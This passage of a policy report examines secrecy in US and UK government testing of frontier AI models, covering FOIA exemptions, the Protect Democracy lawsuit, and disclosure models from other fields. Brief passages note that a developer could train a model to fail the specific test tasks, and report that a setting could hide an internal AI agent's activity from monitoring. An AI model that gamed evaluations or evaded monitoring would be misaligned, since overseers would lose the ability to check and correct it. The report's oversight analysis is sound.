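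In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), Republican senator Ted Budd supported the NSA's involvement but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". This arrangement would resemble Britain's, where an institute publishes but security agencies mostly do not.

None of these differences explains why the White House has kept the voluntary framework private. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that the order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". That describes what officials are free to do but gives no security reason for doing it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling", according to Fortune (2026). The text was still unpublished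 in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed among the unknowns whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Publishing that answer would not teach an attacker anything about how to break into a computer.

### The dispute over secret thresholds

Juan Londoño, writing for the Cato Institute (2026), accepts that officials should hide details that could help someone launch a cyberattack. He sees no justification for hiding "relatively safe information" such as the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging it. A definition doesn't explain how to carry out an attack, so concerns about information hazards hardly apply.

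The objection to his argument is that developers who know the exact threshold can keep their models just below it. No American official is known to have given this reason for secrecy, though AISI's worry about "manipulation" is similar.

De Mooy (2026) offers export controls as a model for openness in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. For decades, US rules have set public limits, such as on encryption key length, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. She suggests a public screen for AI models, based on computing power or capability, with classified tests behind it.

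Export controls also provide the best evidence in favor of disclosure. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of powerful chips that could exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip that exchanged data at 400. Commerce tightened the rule a year later. Because the limit was public, Nvidia could easily design around it, but outsiders could also easily see what Nvidia had done and press for a correction.

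A simple calculation shows when secrecy would help. Suppose a developer's model has a cyber score of 65. A government review would cost the developer £10 million in delayed sales, and lowering the score would cost it £1 million per point.

| What the developer believes about the threshold | Cheapest way to avoid review for certain | Cost | Expected saving | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
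| It is exactly 60 | Reduce the score to 59 | £6 million | £10 million | Reduces the score |
| It is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 70 | Reduce the score to 50 | £15 million | £7.5 million | Leaves the model alone |
| It is equally likely to be anywhere from 58 to 62 | Reduce the score to 58 | £7 million | £10 million | Reduces the score |

In the middle row, the model has a 75% chance of being above the threshold, so avoiding review saves an expected £7.5 million. A smaller reduction isn't worthwhile either, because each point costs £1 million and lowers the expected cost of review by only £500,000. Secrecy works here only while the developer is very unsure of the number, because a developer that can guess it to within a few points behaves almost as if it knew it.

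The order may help developers guess the threshold, because it lets them ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. If a developer asked about several versions of one model, each answer could halve the range of possible thresholds, and three answers would narrow a 20-point range to 2.5 points. Officials can make this harder by refusing to answer repeated questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that they also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, which would leave less time for several attempts.

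Secrecy is also least effective against the companies most likely to build a covered model. Campus Technology, citing Politico, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had read and commented on a draft of the framework. They may not know the classified threshold, but they know far more than a start-up whose model is unlikely to come near it.

A developer can get below the threshold by making the model worse at attacking computers, which achieves much of what the government wanted. But the developer could also lower the score without reducing the model's ability, for example by training it to fail the particular tasks in the test. To do that reliably, the developer needs to know the tasks. Keeping the tasks secret therefore protects the test better than keeping the threshold secret, and the government can still publish a definition.

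The reported definition of a covered model is too vague to exploit. Axios' sources described a covered model as a closed one with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, and said the framework did not clearly define either. Axios has already made public the gap most useful to a developer who wants to avoid review, which is that the framework excludes open models. A company could therefore avoid review by letting anyone download its model. Few companies would give away their best product for that reason, but if one did, the model would be harder to control than if the government had reviewed it.

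Secret thresholds also have drawbacks. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned that officials could widen or narrow the review without telling the public. A developer that believes the NSA has made a mistake also has little basis for challenging it. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, complained of "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest", according to Breaking Defense (2026). He pointed out that a developer can't refuse the label even if it refuses to hand over its model.

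A government could reduce the risk of mistakes without publishing the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. It proposes that research centres with security clearance, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluations. The centres take no money from AI developers, which makes them more independent than auditors hired by the companies. But the Defense Department funds many of them, so those centres would be checking the work of an agency within the department that funds them.

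## Freedom of information requests and legal limits on disclosure

A government that doesn't publish a test result may still have to release records about it if someone asks. American, British and EU law all give outsiders a right to request official documents, and all three let officials refuse on security or commercial grounds. The right covers only existing records, so a requester can't make a government run a test or explain a decision that nobody wrote down. Requesters also can't use these laws to get files that only the developer holds.

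### The American exemptions

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency normally has 20 working days to answer. The act has nine exemptions, four of which matter most for AI testing.

| Exemption | What it protects | Example from AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Properly classified national security information | The threshold for covered frontier models |
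| 3 | Information that another statute makes secret | Software flaws that companies report under a cybersecurity law |
| 4 | Trade secrets, and confidential commercial information obtained from a person or company | The workings of a developer's filters |
| 5 | Internal advice and legally privileged communications | A staff memo on whether to restrict a model |

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2025) explained that Exemption 1 covers information only if it meets the criteria of Executive Order 13526, which sets the rules for classification, and officials have classified it properly under that order. Since 2016, an agency must also reasonably foresee that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, unless another law forbids release.

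When only part of a record is exempt, the agency must release the rest. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado stated the usual limit, that an agency may withhold non-exempt parts that are "inextricably intertwined" with exempt ones. An agency could black out a threshold in a sentence and release the rest of the page, but it need not release the remainder if only disconnected words would be left.

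The Supreme Court made Exemption 4 easier for agencies to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Agriculture Department for each store's annual food stamp sales. The Court rejected a 1974 test under which the government generally had to show that release would probably cause "substantial competitive harm". It held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is required.

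The decision changed less for voluntary AI testing than for other kinds of regulation, because the federal appeals court in Washington had used a looser rule since 1992 for information that companies volunteer. But developers can still learn from it how to protect themselves. In *New AI Executive Order*, the law firm Jenner & Block told them to insist on "appropriate assurance" that the government will protect their information before they hand over a model. A developer that gets this promise in writing is much closer to meeting the Court's test.

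Exemption 4 is also limited to information from outside the government. In *Bloomberg v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2010), a federal appeals court in New York ordered the Federal Reserve to disclose which banks had taken its emergency loans. The banks had supplied their applications, but the information that a loan was made came from the Federal Reserve's own decision to lend.

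### Protect Democracy's request and lawsuit

The main test of these rules is Protect Democracy's attempt to get the White House's testing framework. On 7 August 2026, the group sent the same request to ONCD, the Treasury, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. The request, *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), listed six kinds of record. Three concerned the framework's text, the companies that had joined or might join it, and its legal authority. The other three concerned the terms, participants and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House launched in July. The group also asked for any separable parts of exempt records and for a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record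 and gives the reason for withholding it.

ONCD replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". The explanation was plausible, since the office counted 144 backlogged requests and 110 processed in a quarterly report (Office of the National Cyber Director, 2026). Clearing the backlog at that pace would take about four months. The office was also new to the work, and had proposed its first FOIA regulations only that March (*Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act*, Office of the National Cyber Director, 2026).

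Protect Democracy took the reply as a refusal to expedite its request and sued all four agencies on 1 September. It argued that the records would lose their value within weeks, since each new model could go through the secret process before the public learned the rules. Its proposed order (Protect Democracy, 2026) would require the agencies to search for the records by 15 September and release the non-exempt ones, with an index, by 30 September. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety*, the White House held that there was good reason to keep parts of the evaluation secret and that some tests could contain classified information.

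The science office made its first release quickly, producing 132 pages by 15 September, almost all of them redacted. Marcus (2026) reproduced 20 of the greyed-out pages in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. He could learn little from the release except that Michael Kratsios, who directs the office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

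The same day, the two sides filed a joint report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to AI companies, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes. It dropped its request for a list of the developers taking part in the framework, so the public may not learn which companies agreed to submit their models even if the narrowed request succeeds in full.

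### The 30 withheld records

On 30 October, ONCD wrote on behalf of all four agencies that it was withholding every record it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite an agreement reached in September. Such agreements usually set what an agency will search for and by when, but leave it free to claim exemptions.

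Protect Democracy posted the letter and its Vaughn index online. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a report by a website that covers AI lawsuits, the index lists 60 pages:

| Record | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
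| 28 messages to AI developers identifying trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The agencies released none of the records, but the index gives the framework's title and length. It also shows that, about five weeks before the framework's date, officials were already telling developers which partners they had cleared. The officials must have used other rules at first, or none. The index lists no GOLD EAGLE terms, so either the agencies gave companies no written terms or the search missed them.

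In August, a White House official's remark to Axios implied that the framework was unclassified. Twelve weeks later, ONCD claimed that it was classified, invoking Exemption 1 for the whole document and writing that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That claim is hard to reconcile with the official's remark.

Both statements could be true if officials classified the framework in between. Executive Order 13526 allows classification after a request has arrived, but only document by document and under the direction of the agency head or another designated senior official. Alternatively, the framework may contain a few classified passages, in which case the agencies would have to explain why they can't black those out and release the rest. Or the official who spoke to Axios may have been wrong.

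The letter's phrase "grave damage" does not exactly match any of the executive order's three classification levels, which cover information whose release could cause "damage", "serious damage" or "exceptionally grave damage". This may be loose drafting, but a judge would probably want to know which level applied, who chose it and when.

For Exemption 3, the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that companies share with the government. The government wrote the framework, so the exemption seems to fit only passages that repeat what companies told it. Axios reported that the framework was supposed to cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. A rule about who signs a nondisclosure agreement does not obviously qualify as a "defensive measure".

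Exemption 5 covers several privileges, including one that protects advice officials give before a decision. The Freedom of the Press Foundation calls Exemption 5 the "withhold it because you want to" exemption and points out that agencies can choose not to use it. The privilege fits the draft executive order well, since the president signed the final version nine days later. The case for withholding the framework is weak if the 31 July document is the finished text, because the Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975) that agencies cannot use the privilege to withhold the rules they actually apply.

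The government also claims the presidential communications privilege, which can protect final documents as well as drafts. Courts treat it as harder to overcome, according to CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege*, and the administration has recently used it to withhold other legal papers. But in 2013 a judge on the same Washington court ordered the release of President Barack Obama's unclassified directive on foreign aid, partly because the White House had circulated it well beyond the president's close advisers. Officials discussed the AI framework with developers, which could help Protect Democracy make a similar argument.

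The agencies cite the draft executive order as their record of the legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE, although the draft predates both. They may have no other written analysis, or they may have read the request narrowly.

The government has a better case for withholding the names of trusted partners. It says officials derived the names from confidential customer lists that developers submitted for national security purposes. Many companies keep such lists private, and a foreign intelligence service could use the names to decide where to try to steal a powerful model. But under *Argus Leader*, a customer's name is not confidential if the developer has already made it public. Protect Democracy could also cite the *Bloomberg* ruling, since a developer supplied the list but the government decided whom to clear. A court in Washington does not have to follow that ruling, and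 might reply that the cleared names would reveal much of the original list.

To get a passage released, Protect Democracy has to defeat every exemption the government claims for it. The government bears the burden of proof, but judges usually defer to officials on classification.

### What a judge can do

Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the exemptions when it published its account on 6 November, and none appears to have followed. The agencies would usually defend their claims next in sworn statements, and if those are too vague, the judge can read the records in private. In *Center for Public Integrity v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2020), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia asked to see withheld material because the department's index and statements were deficient. The same judge had already ruled that an order for fast production covered only non-exempt records.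 An early win for Protect Democracy would therefore have brought the agencies' answer sooner but not necessarily changed it.

Agencies have refused to release whole sets of AI records before. The Defense Department turned down a request for about 5,000 pages on Project Maven, its programme for analysing drone footage with AI, according to The Intercept (2019). Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists thought it "doubtful" that none of it could be released, and described blanket use of an exemption as the easiest option. A judge could read the 60 pages at issue in the Protect Democracy case in an afternoon, which is a much lighter burden than checking 5,000.

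### Asking for a test result

Protect Democracy's lawsuit can't lead to the release of a model's scores, because the group didn't ask for any and sent no request to NIST. A request to NIST for CAISI's report on a named American model would raise different questions.

Suppose a CAISI test report describes the developer's filters, lists the attacks that worked and gives a success rate of 30%. The developer supplied the description in confidence, so Exemption 4 probably covers it. The list of attacks might be classified. Government testers produced the success rate, so the requester could argue that it did not come from the developer. CAISI could reply that the rate reveals something about a confidential product, but that argument would be weaker once the model was on sale, because anyone could then run a similar test. The judge would also have to consider foreseeable harm. Since *Argus Leader*,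 some judges have required harm to the company's business, while others have accepted the loss of confidentiality as harm in itself.

A request to the NSA would be much less likely to succeed. A 1959 statute protects information about the agency's activities, so its records fall under Exemption 3 even when they are not classified. Exemptions 1 and 3 often overlap for intelligence agencies. In a ruling on the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, summarised by the Department of Justice (2025), the main question under both exemptions was whether disclosure would reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods. An agency may also refuse to confirm that a record exists if the answer would reveal a secret. Moving tests from CAISI to the NSA, as the proposed American AI Security Act would do, would therefore reduce what the public can compel the government to disclose.

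### British requests and parliamentary questions

AISI is part of central government, so the UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to it. Some of the act's exemptions are absolute, while others are qualified, meaning officials must release the information unless the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in disclosing it.

| Section | What it protects | Public-interest test? | Possible use for an AISI test |
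|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | Information from or about the security and intelligence agencies | No | Advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ |
| 24 | Other information, where secrecy is needed for national security | Yes | A method for getting past a model's safeguards |
| 27 | Relations with other countries, and confidential information from them | Yes | Messages from Washington about access to new models |
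| 41 | Information that someone else supplied in confidence | Not under the act itself | A developer's account of its filters |
| 43 | Trade secrets and commercial interests | Yes | A bad result for an unreleased model |

Section 41 applies only if releasing the information would be a breach of confidence that a court would act on. Courts allow a public-interest defence to such claims, so officials still have to consider the public interest indirectly. The public body must also have obtained the information from someone else. In 2006 a tribunal ruled that the jointly agreed terms of a contract between Derry City Council and Ryanair were not information the council had "obtained" from the airline. By that reasoning, section 41 would not cover the main terms of an AISI access agreement, although it could cover technical details that a developer had put into it. To withhold the main terms, officials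 would have to rely on section 43 instead and show that release would harm, or be likely to harm, someone's commercial interests.

Officials must meet a stricter test to withhold information under the British commercial exemption, section 43, than under the American Exemption 4 since *Argus Leader*. An assurance of privacy helps a developer in both countries, but section 43 also requires officials to show evidence of harm and then weigh the public interest.

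A separate exemption, section 22A, protects ongoing research if its findings are due for publication and early release would cause harm. It is also subject to the public-interest test. AISI could use it to withhold a result until its own report was ready, but not for a test it never planned to write up.

A central government department can refuse a request that would cost more than £600 to answer, counted as 24 hours of work. A request for every test of every model would probably exceed the limit, but a request for the dates on which AISI received one named model should not. A requester who is refused can ask for an internal review, complain to the Information Commissioner and then appeal to a tribunal. This can take more than a year, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

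Members of Parliament can get answers faster than people who make freedom of information requests, but they have less power to challenge bad ones. Under the Ministerial Code, ministers should be as open as possible with Parliament and withhold information only when disclosure would not be in the public interest. No tribunal enforces this, so a questioner could not appeal against Narayan's reply about the memoranda or Burnham's about Mythos 5.1. If someone made a freedom of information request for the date AISI received the model, if it ever did, officials would have to give the date, cite an exemption or refuse to confirm or deny that they held this information. The requester could then challenge their response.

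### Model reports in the European Union

The EU's AI Act gives regulators legal powers that AISI and CAISI lack. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce these duties with fines.

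A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the companies that signed it. By the time a signatory puts a model on the European market, it sends the AI Office a model report with the results of its risk assessments and the safeguards it has chosen. A signatory acting in good faith can take up to 15 extra working days if it supplies an interim report. The AI Office receives the full version, except for anything that national security law requires the developer to remove, so an American company could have to leave out a classified NSA finding. Signatories also provide outside evaluators' reports, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, so the code does not override a developer's agreement with AISI.

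Article 78 of the act requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. They must protect trade secrets and source code, the effectiveness of inspections and investigations, public and national security, legal proceedings, and classified information. They may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it.

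EU citizens and residents can still request Commission documents, including model reports, under Regulation 1049/2001, and the Commission must consider releasing part of a document if it withholds the rest. It can refuse access to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. That exception does not apply when the Commission refuses access to protect public security or international relations. A requester who wanted a model's jailbreak rate would have to show why the public needed it, and the Commission would normally consult the developer before deciding.

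Under the code, developers that have signed it publish summaries of their own model reports when this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. The AI Office can compare the summary with the full report and object if the summary is misleading, but outsiders see only the summary.

### California and New York

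California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier model developers to publish a report when they release a new model. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement. A developer could probably meet the last requirement without naming CAISI or reporting its findings separately.

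The law lets developers redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years. These explanations resemble a Vaughn index, except that the developer writes them without waiting for a lawsuit. Readers would at least know that something was missing, which they usually can't tell from a system card.

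Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the largest must send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. SB 53 exempts both kinds of report from the state's public records law, so journalists can't obtain them through a records request. From 2027, the office must publish an anonymised annual summary of the incidents. The summaries will probably show how often incidents happen, but customers may not be able to tell whose models were involved.

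New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to publish their safety protocols with "appropriate redactions" to protect trade secrets, public safety and private information about employees and customers. State officials could see a version with only the redactions that federal law required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to SB 53.

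Apart from trade secrets, New York's general public records law protects companies' submissions when disclosure would cause "substantial injury to the competitive position" of the company. This is close to the test the Supreme Court rejected for FOIA in *Argus Leader*. For records that no other state law exempts, a developer in New York would have to show probable harm to its business, while under FOIA it might only need to show that it had kept the information private and that officials had promised to do the same.

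## Ways of publishing part of a finding

Several bodies outside AI publish findings about named commercial products while withholding the most sensitive details. Their rules settle questions that AISI and CAISI have mostly left open, such as who removes those details and how long they stay secret. But each arrangement relies on something that AI testing lacks.

### Common Criteria certificates

Common Criteria is an international standard for checking the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. A developer hires a laboratory to evaluate its product against a written specification. A national certification body supervises the laboratory and publishes the outcome, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria*.

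Each certificate comes with two public documents. A certification report describes the evaluation and how to use the product securely, and a Security Target sets out which security properties the laboratory evaluated, according to the centre's *Certified products* page. The laboratory's own technical report, which records its tests and often contains design details, is not published. The developer can remove trade secrets from the Security Target before publication, but the certification body decides what goes into the certification report.

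A certified product can still have a serious flaw. In *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017), Nemec, Sys and colleagues showed that security chips made by Infineon had been generating weak encryption keys for years. Anyone with a card's public key could, at some expense, work out the private one. Some of the chips had Common Criteria certificates, and the flaw affected about 750,000 Estonian identity cards. The researchers found it by studying the keys the chips produced. They blamed the secrecy of the design for delaying the discovery, even though experts had examined the design privately. According to the encyclopaedia article *IEC 15408*, critics also complain that evaluators spend more effort on a product's paperwork than on its security.

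Copying the whole scheme for AI would be premature, because an official certificate for a model would look more authoritative than the evidence behind it. A certificate covers one version of a product in a stated configuration, but developers often change a model up to the day of its launch and afterwards. Common Criteria laboratories also work from agreed specifications, which AI testers don't yet have. The Semafor columnist who played down the secrecy of the White House framework conceded that nobody tests drugs or cars by secret methods, but compared AI to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, when safety rules and the science behind them were decades from maturity.

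The Security Target would transfer more easily, because a government can state what it tested without certifying anything. Devin Lynch, a former director at ONCD, asked for something similar in May 2026. Cybersecurity Dive quoted him as saying that CAISI would have to "define, and publish, what it's testing for, not just who it's testing with".

### The reports on Huawei

For years, British officials publicly criticised the security of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms supplier, without telling attackers how to break into its equipment. A Huawei subsidiary owned the centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, that evaluated the equipment, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report* (2021). The National Cyber Security Centre directed the work, and its head chaired the oversight board, which included a Huawei executive and reported on the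 work every year to the National Security Adviser.

The board's 2019 report found "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering but did not attribute them to interference by the Chinese state, according to Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019). Capacity Media's *Huawei's 2bn software programme not enough to ensure security, says UK* reported that the centre had privately told British telecoms operators about "several hundred vulnerabilities and issues" in the previous year. The public got the judgement and a rough count, while the companies running the equipment got the details. The next report disclosed a flaw "of national significance", but only after it had been repaired. According to ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports*, Huawei's equipment had the flaw in 2019 and nobody exploited it before the repair.

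That report, the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020*, has a notice on its cover that the information is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. The government could still publish it, and did, because an exemption lets officials refuse a request but doesn't stop them from publishing.

Publicity did not get enough of Huawei's flaws fixed. In 2021 the board credited the company with "considerable progress" in some areas but found "no overall improvement" in its software engineering and security over three years, according to Total Telecom's *The good, the bad and the unclear*. Britain had by then decided to remove Huawei from its 5G networks, mainly because American sanctions had cut the company off from chip suppliers. Readers also could not tell whether Huawei's rivals were any better, because Britain had no such centre for Ericsson or Nokia.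 CAISI leaves a similar gap by publishing full reports only on Chinese models.

Ernst & Young audited the testing centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters and had no major concern, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*. The severity of the reports supports that finding, despite the apparent risk of corruption when a supplier owns the testing centre.

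Huawei put up with the criticism because it wanted to keep selling to British operators. AISI has much less influence over an American developer, especially one that offers its best model only to American organisations. An annual report would also be too slow for AI. OpenAI launched two more GPT-6 models 19 days after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

### Letters rejecting new drugs

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a "complete response letter" explaining why. For decades it kept most of these letters confidential. Its regulations prohibit it from disclosing even that a company has applied, unless the application is already public, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Commissioner Makary Promises Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters* (2025).

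Companies told the public very little about what the letters contained. The FDA cited a 2015 study in which its own researchers compared letters with the companies' announcements and found that the announcements left out 85% of the agency's concerns about safety and efficacy. Seven letters reported higher death rates among treated patients, but only one of the matching press releases mentioned this, according to Pharmacy Times (2025). These findings are the best evidence from any of these fields of what happens when a regulator leaves disclosure to the company. They may overstate the problem for AI, since a system card is much longer than a press release and covers more bad news.

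In July 2025 the FDA published about 200 letters on drugs it had since approved, but only about 14 had not already been public, according to the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills. The FDA made a larger change on 4 September, when it released 89 more letters, generally on pending or withdrawn applications. It also promised to publish new letters promptly, naming the companies but removing trade secrets.

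FDA staff make the redactions. Hogan Lovells' *FDA releasing complete response letters for drugs and biologics* reported that the law firm knew of no company the agency had asked to check them, and another firm, Sidley, questioned whether the agency had the resources to do the job properly. The policy may also be unlawful. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Complete Response Letters for Unapproved Drugs* (2025) argued that it appeared to break the FDA's own confidentiality rules. All three firms advise drug companies, so they have a reason to be critical, but a trade secret published by mistake can't be made secret again. A testing body should change its confidentiality rules before it starts publishing, and let the developer check the draft.

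The FDA can be this open because companies need its approval to sell a new drug in the United States. A drug company that dislikes the publicity still has to apply, while an AI developer can stop volunteering its models. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, May 2026) argued that the administration had no authority to make AI vetting compulsory. According to MeriTalk, the proposed American AI Security Act would grant that authority, with a 30-day review that officials could extend by 30 days. A less ambitious bill would let CAISI ask participating developers how much of their research is done by AI without human review. Participation would remain voluntary, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*.

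A rejection letter also explains a decision about a fixed product, whereas AISI and CAISI make no decision after a test, and the model they tested may still change.

### Software flaws and the 90-day deadline

Project Zero is a Google team that looks for security flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. It reports each flaw privately to the supplier, which then has 90 days to release a fix. If the supplier meets the deadline, the team normally publishes the details 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it. Otherwise, the team publishes the details at the deadline, according to Google Project Zero (2019), a policy page the team has since updated.

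In July 2025 Google Project Zero began a trial of earlier notices, in which it adds a flaw to a public list within about a week of reporting it to the vendor. Willis (2025) explained that flaws are often in components that other companies build into their products, and that those companies can take a long time to pass on the fix. *Reporting Transparency* (Google Project Zero, 2025) shows, for example, that the team reported a flaw in Microsoft Windows on 17 July and that the 90-day deadline would expire on 15 October. According to The Record, the notices contain no technical details or attack code.

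In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that he had "mixed feelings" about the change. Such a notice puts pressure on the supplier, but users can't tell from it how worried they should be. Deadlines have caused trouble too. In January 2015 Google published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. The next month Google added a grace period of up to 14 days for suppliers that are about to finish a fix.

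Project Zero can keep to its deadline because it tests products that anyone can get. AISI and CAISI could do the same with open-weight models, but they need developers' cooperation to test unreleased ones. The method also works only if a fix exists. A developer can repair a filter that lets through requests in a certain code, but it can't remove dangerous knowledge from a model that people have already downloaded. In that case, publishing the attack at a deadline would harm the public more than the developer.

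### A register of tests

A public list of tested models would make developers' silence easier to interpret. It could follow the format of Project Zero's list, giving each model's name and version, the dates of the test and a date for the report. The nearest proposal, PauseAI's open letter of August 2025, would make Google responsible for naming outside testers, whereas a government register would not depend on the developer.

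*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a standard way of reporting AI tests. Evaluators would also state whether they had tested earlier versions without reporting the results, who received the results at each stage, and what legal or strategic limits applied to publication. The proposal calls unreported tests a "file-drawer" risk, after scientists' habit of leaving disappointing studies in a drawer instead of publishing them.

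Its most technical suggestion is that evaluators publish a hash of any test plan they keep private. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a document. Changing a single letter produces a completely different code, and nobody can feasibly create a second document with the same one. A government could use the same method for results:

1. The testers write their result *m* in a document and choose a long random number *r*.
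2. They calculate the hash *h* = *H*(*r*, *m*) and put *h* in the register on release day.
3. When they later publish *m* and *r*, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that it gives *h*.

The random number *r* prevents outsiders from guessing *m*. If *m* were a score from 0 to 100 and were hashed without *r*, an outsider could hash all 101 possible scores and see which one matched. With *r* included, the outsider would have to guess *r* as well.

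A hash would have been useful in a case like CAISI's in June 2026, when officials told the centre to stop publishing. If it had registered hashes of its finished reports, readers could later have confirmed that nobody had rewritten them during the halt. But a hash doesn't force a government to publish the document, and it can't show that the result was right.

### Summaries first, full reports later

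*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski, Gleave and Cundy, 2025) proposes that when full disclosure would be dangerous, developers give government institutes their complete methods and results in confidence. The institutes would then write the public summaries.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) also argues that developers must test a model both before and after adding its safeguards. Reporting both results matters most in a short summary. "The model refused 95% of harmful requests" would reassure readers much less if they also read that, without its safeguards, the model gave better advice on viruses than most specialists.

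Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, set out four levels of disclosure: nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, and a detailed report. They recommend detailed reports at least quarterly, covering the evidence, the main uncertainties and any recommendations the developer has not yet acted on. The developer would then publish a plan for the recommendations it accepts and report on its progress.

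Their proposal concerns independent evaluators who work inside a developer's offices, not government testers, but two early cases suggest that developers can tolerate detailed disclosure. METR spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 and found that changing one software setting could hide an internal AI agent's activity from the company's monitoring. Both the flaw and the company's name are public. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, partly to address gaps they found while drafting their report. Testers who had to publish everything on release day would have no time for such corrections.

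In Congress, disclosure proposals mostly put the duty on developers. The FRONTIER Act would require them to publish information about their most capable models and submit to independent verification (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In November, one of its two sponsors was rewriting it to expand incident reporting and might go ahead without the other (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework would have government and independent experts test models continuously and require developers to disclose material risks (MeriTalk, *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). These plans would produce more information, but the drug letters show the risk of relying on a company's version of an official finding.

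### Closed briefings for legislators

Nobody prominent seems to have published a plan for regular closed briefings on test results. Five senators came close in August when they asked the administration for an unclassified reply with a classified annex. They were in the minority then, but Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so from January their committee chairs can issue subpoenas if officials refuse. Lau and colleagues describe a new cross-party caucus in the House that plans to assess AI incidents through its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. The caucus may hear about a problem quickly, but as an informal group it has no right to see a test report.

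The strongest opposition comes from *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026), which objects to the nine private "AI Insight Forums" that Senator Chuck Schumer organised for senators in 2023. Technology executives had extraordinary access, and the Senate released no full record. Hickok and Rotenberg believe the secrecy contributed to the failure of several AI bills, though Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away, and bills fail for many reasons. They also point out that the 9/11 Commission held public hearings even though its subject was sensitive.

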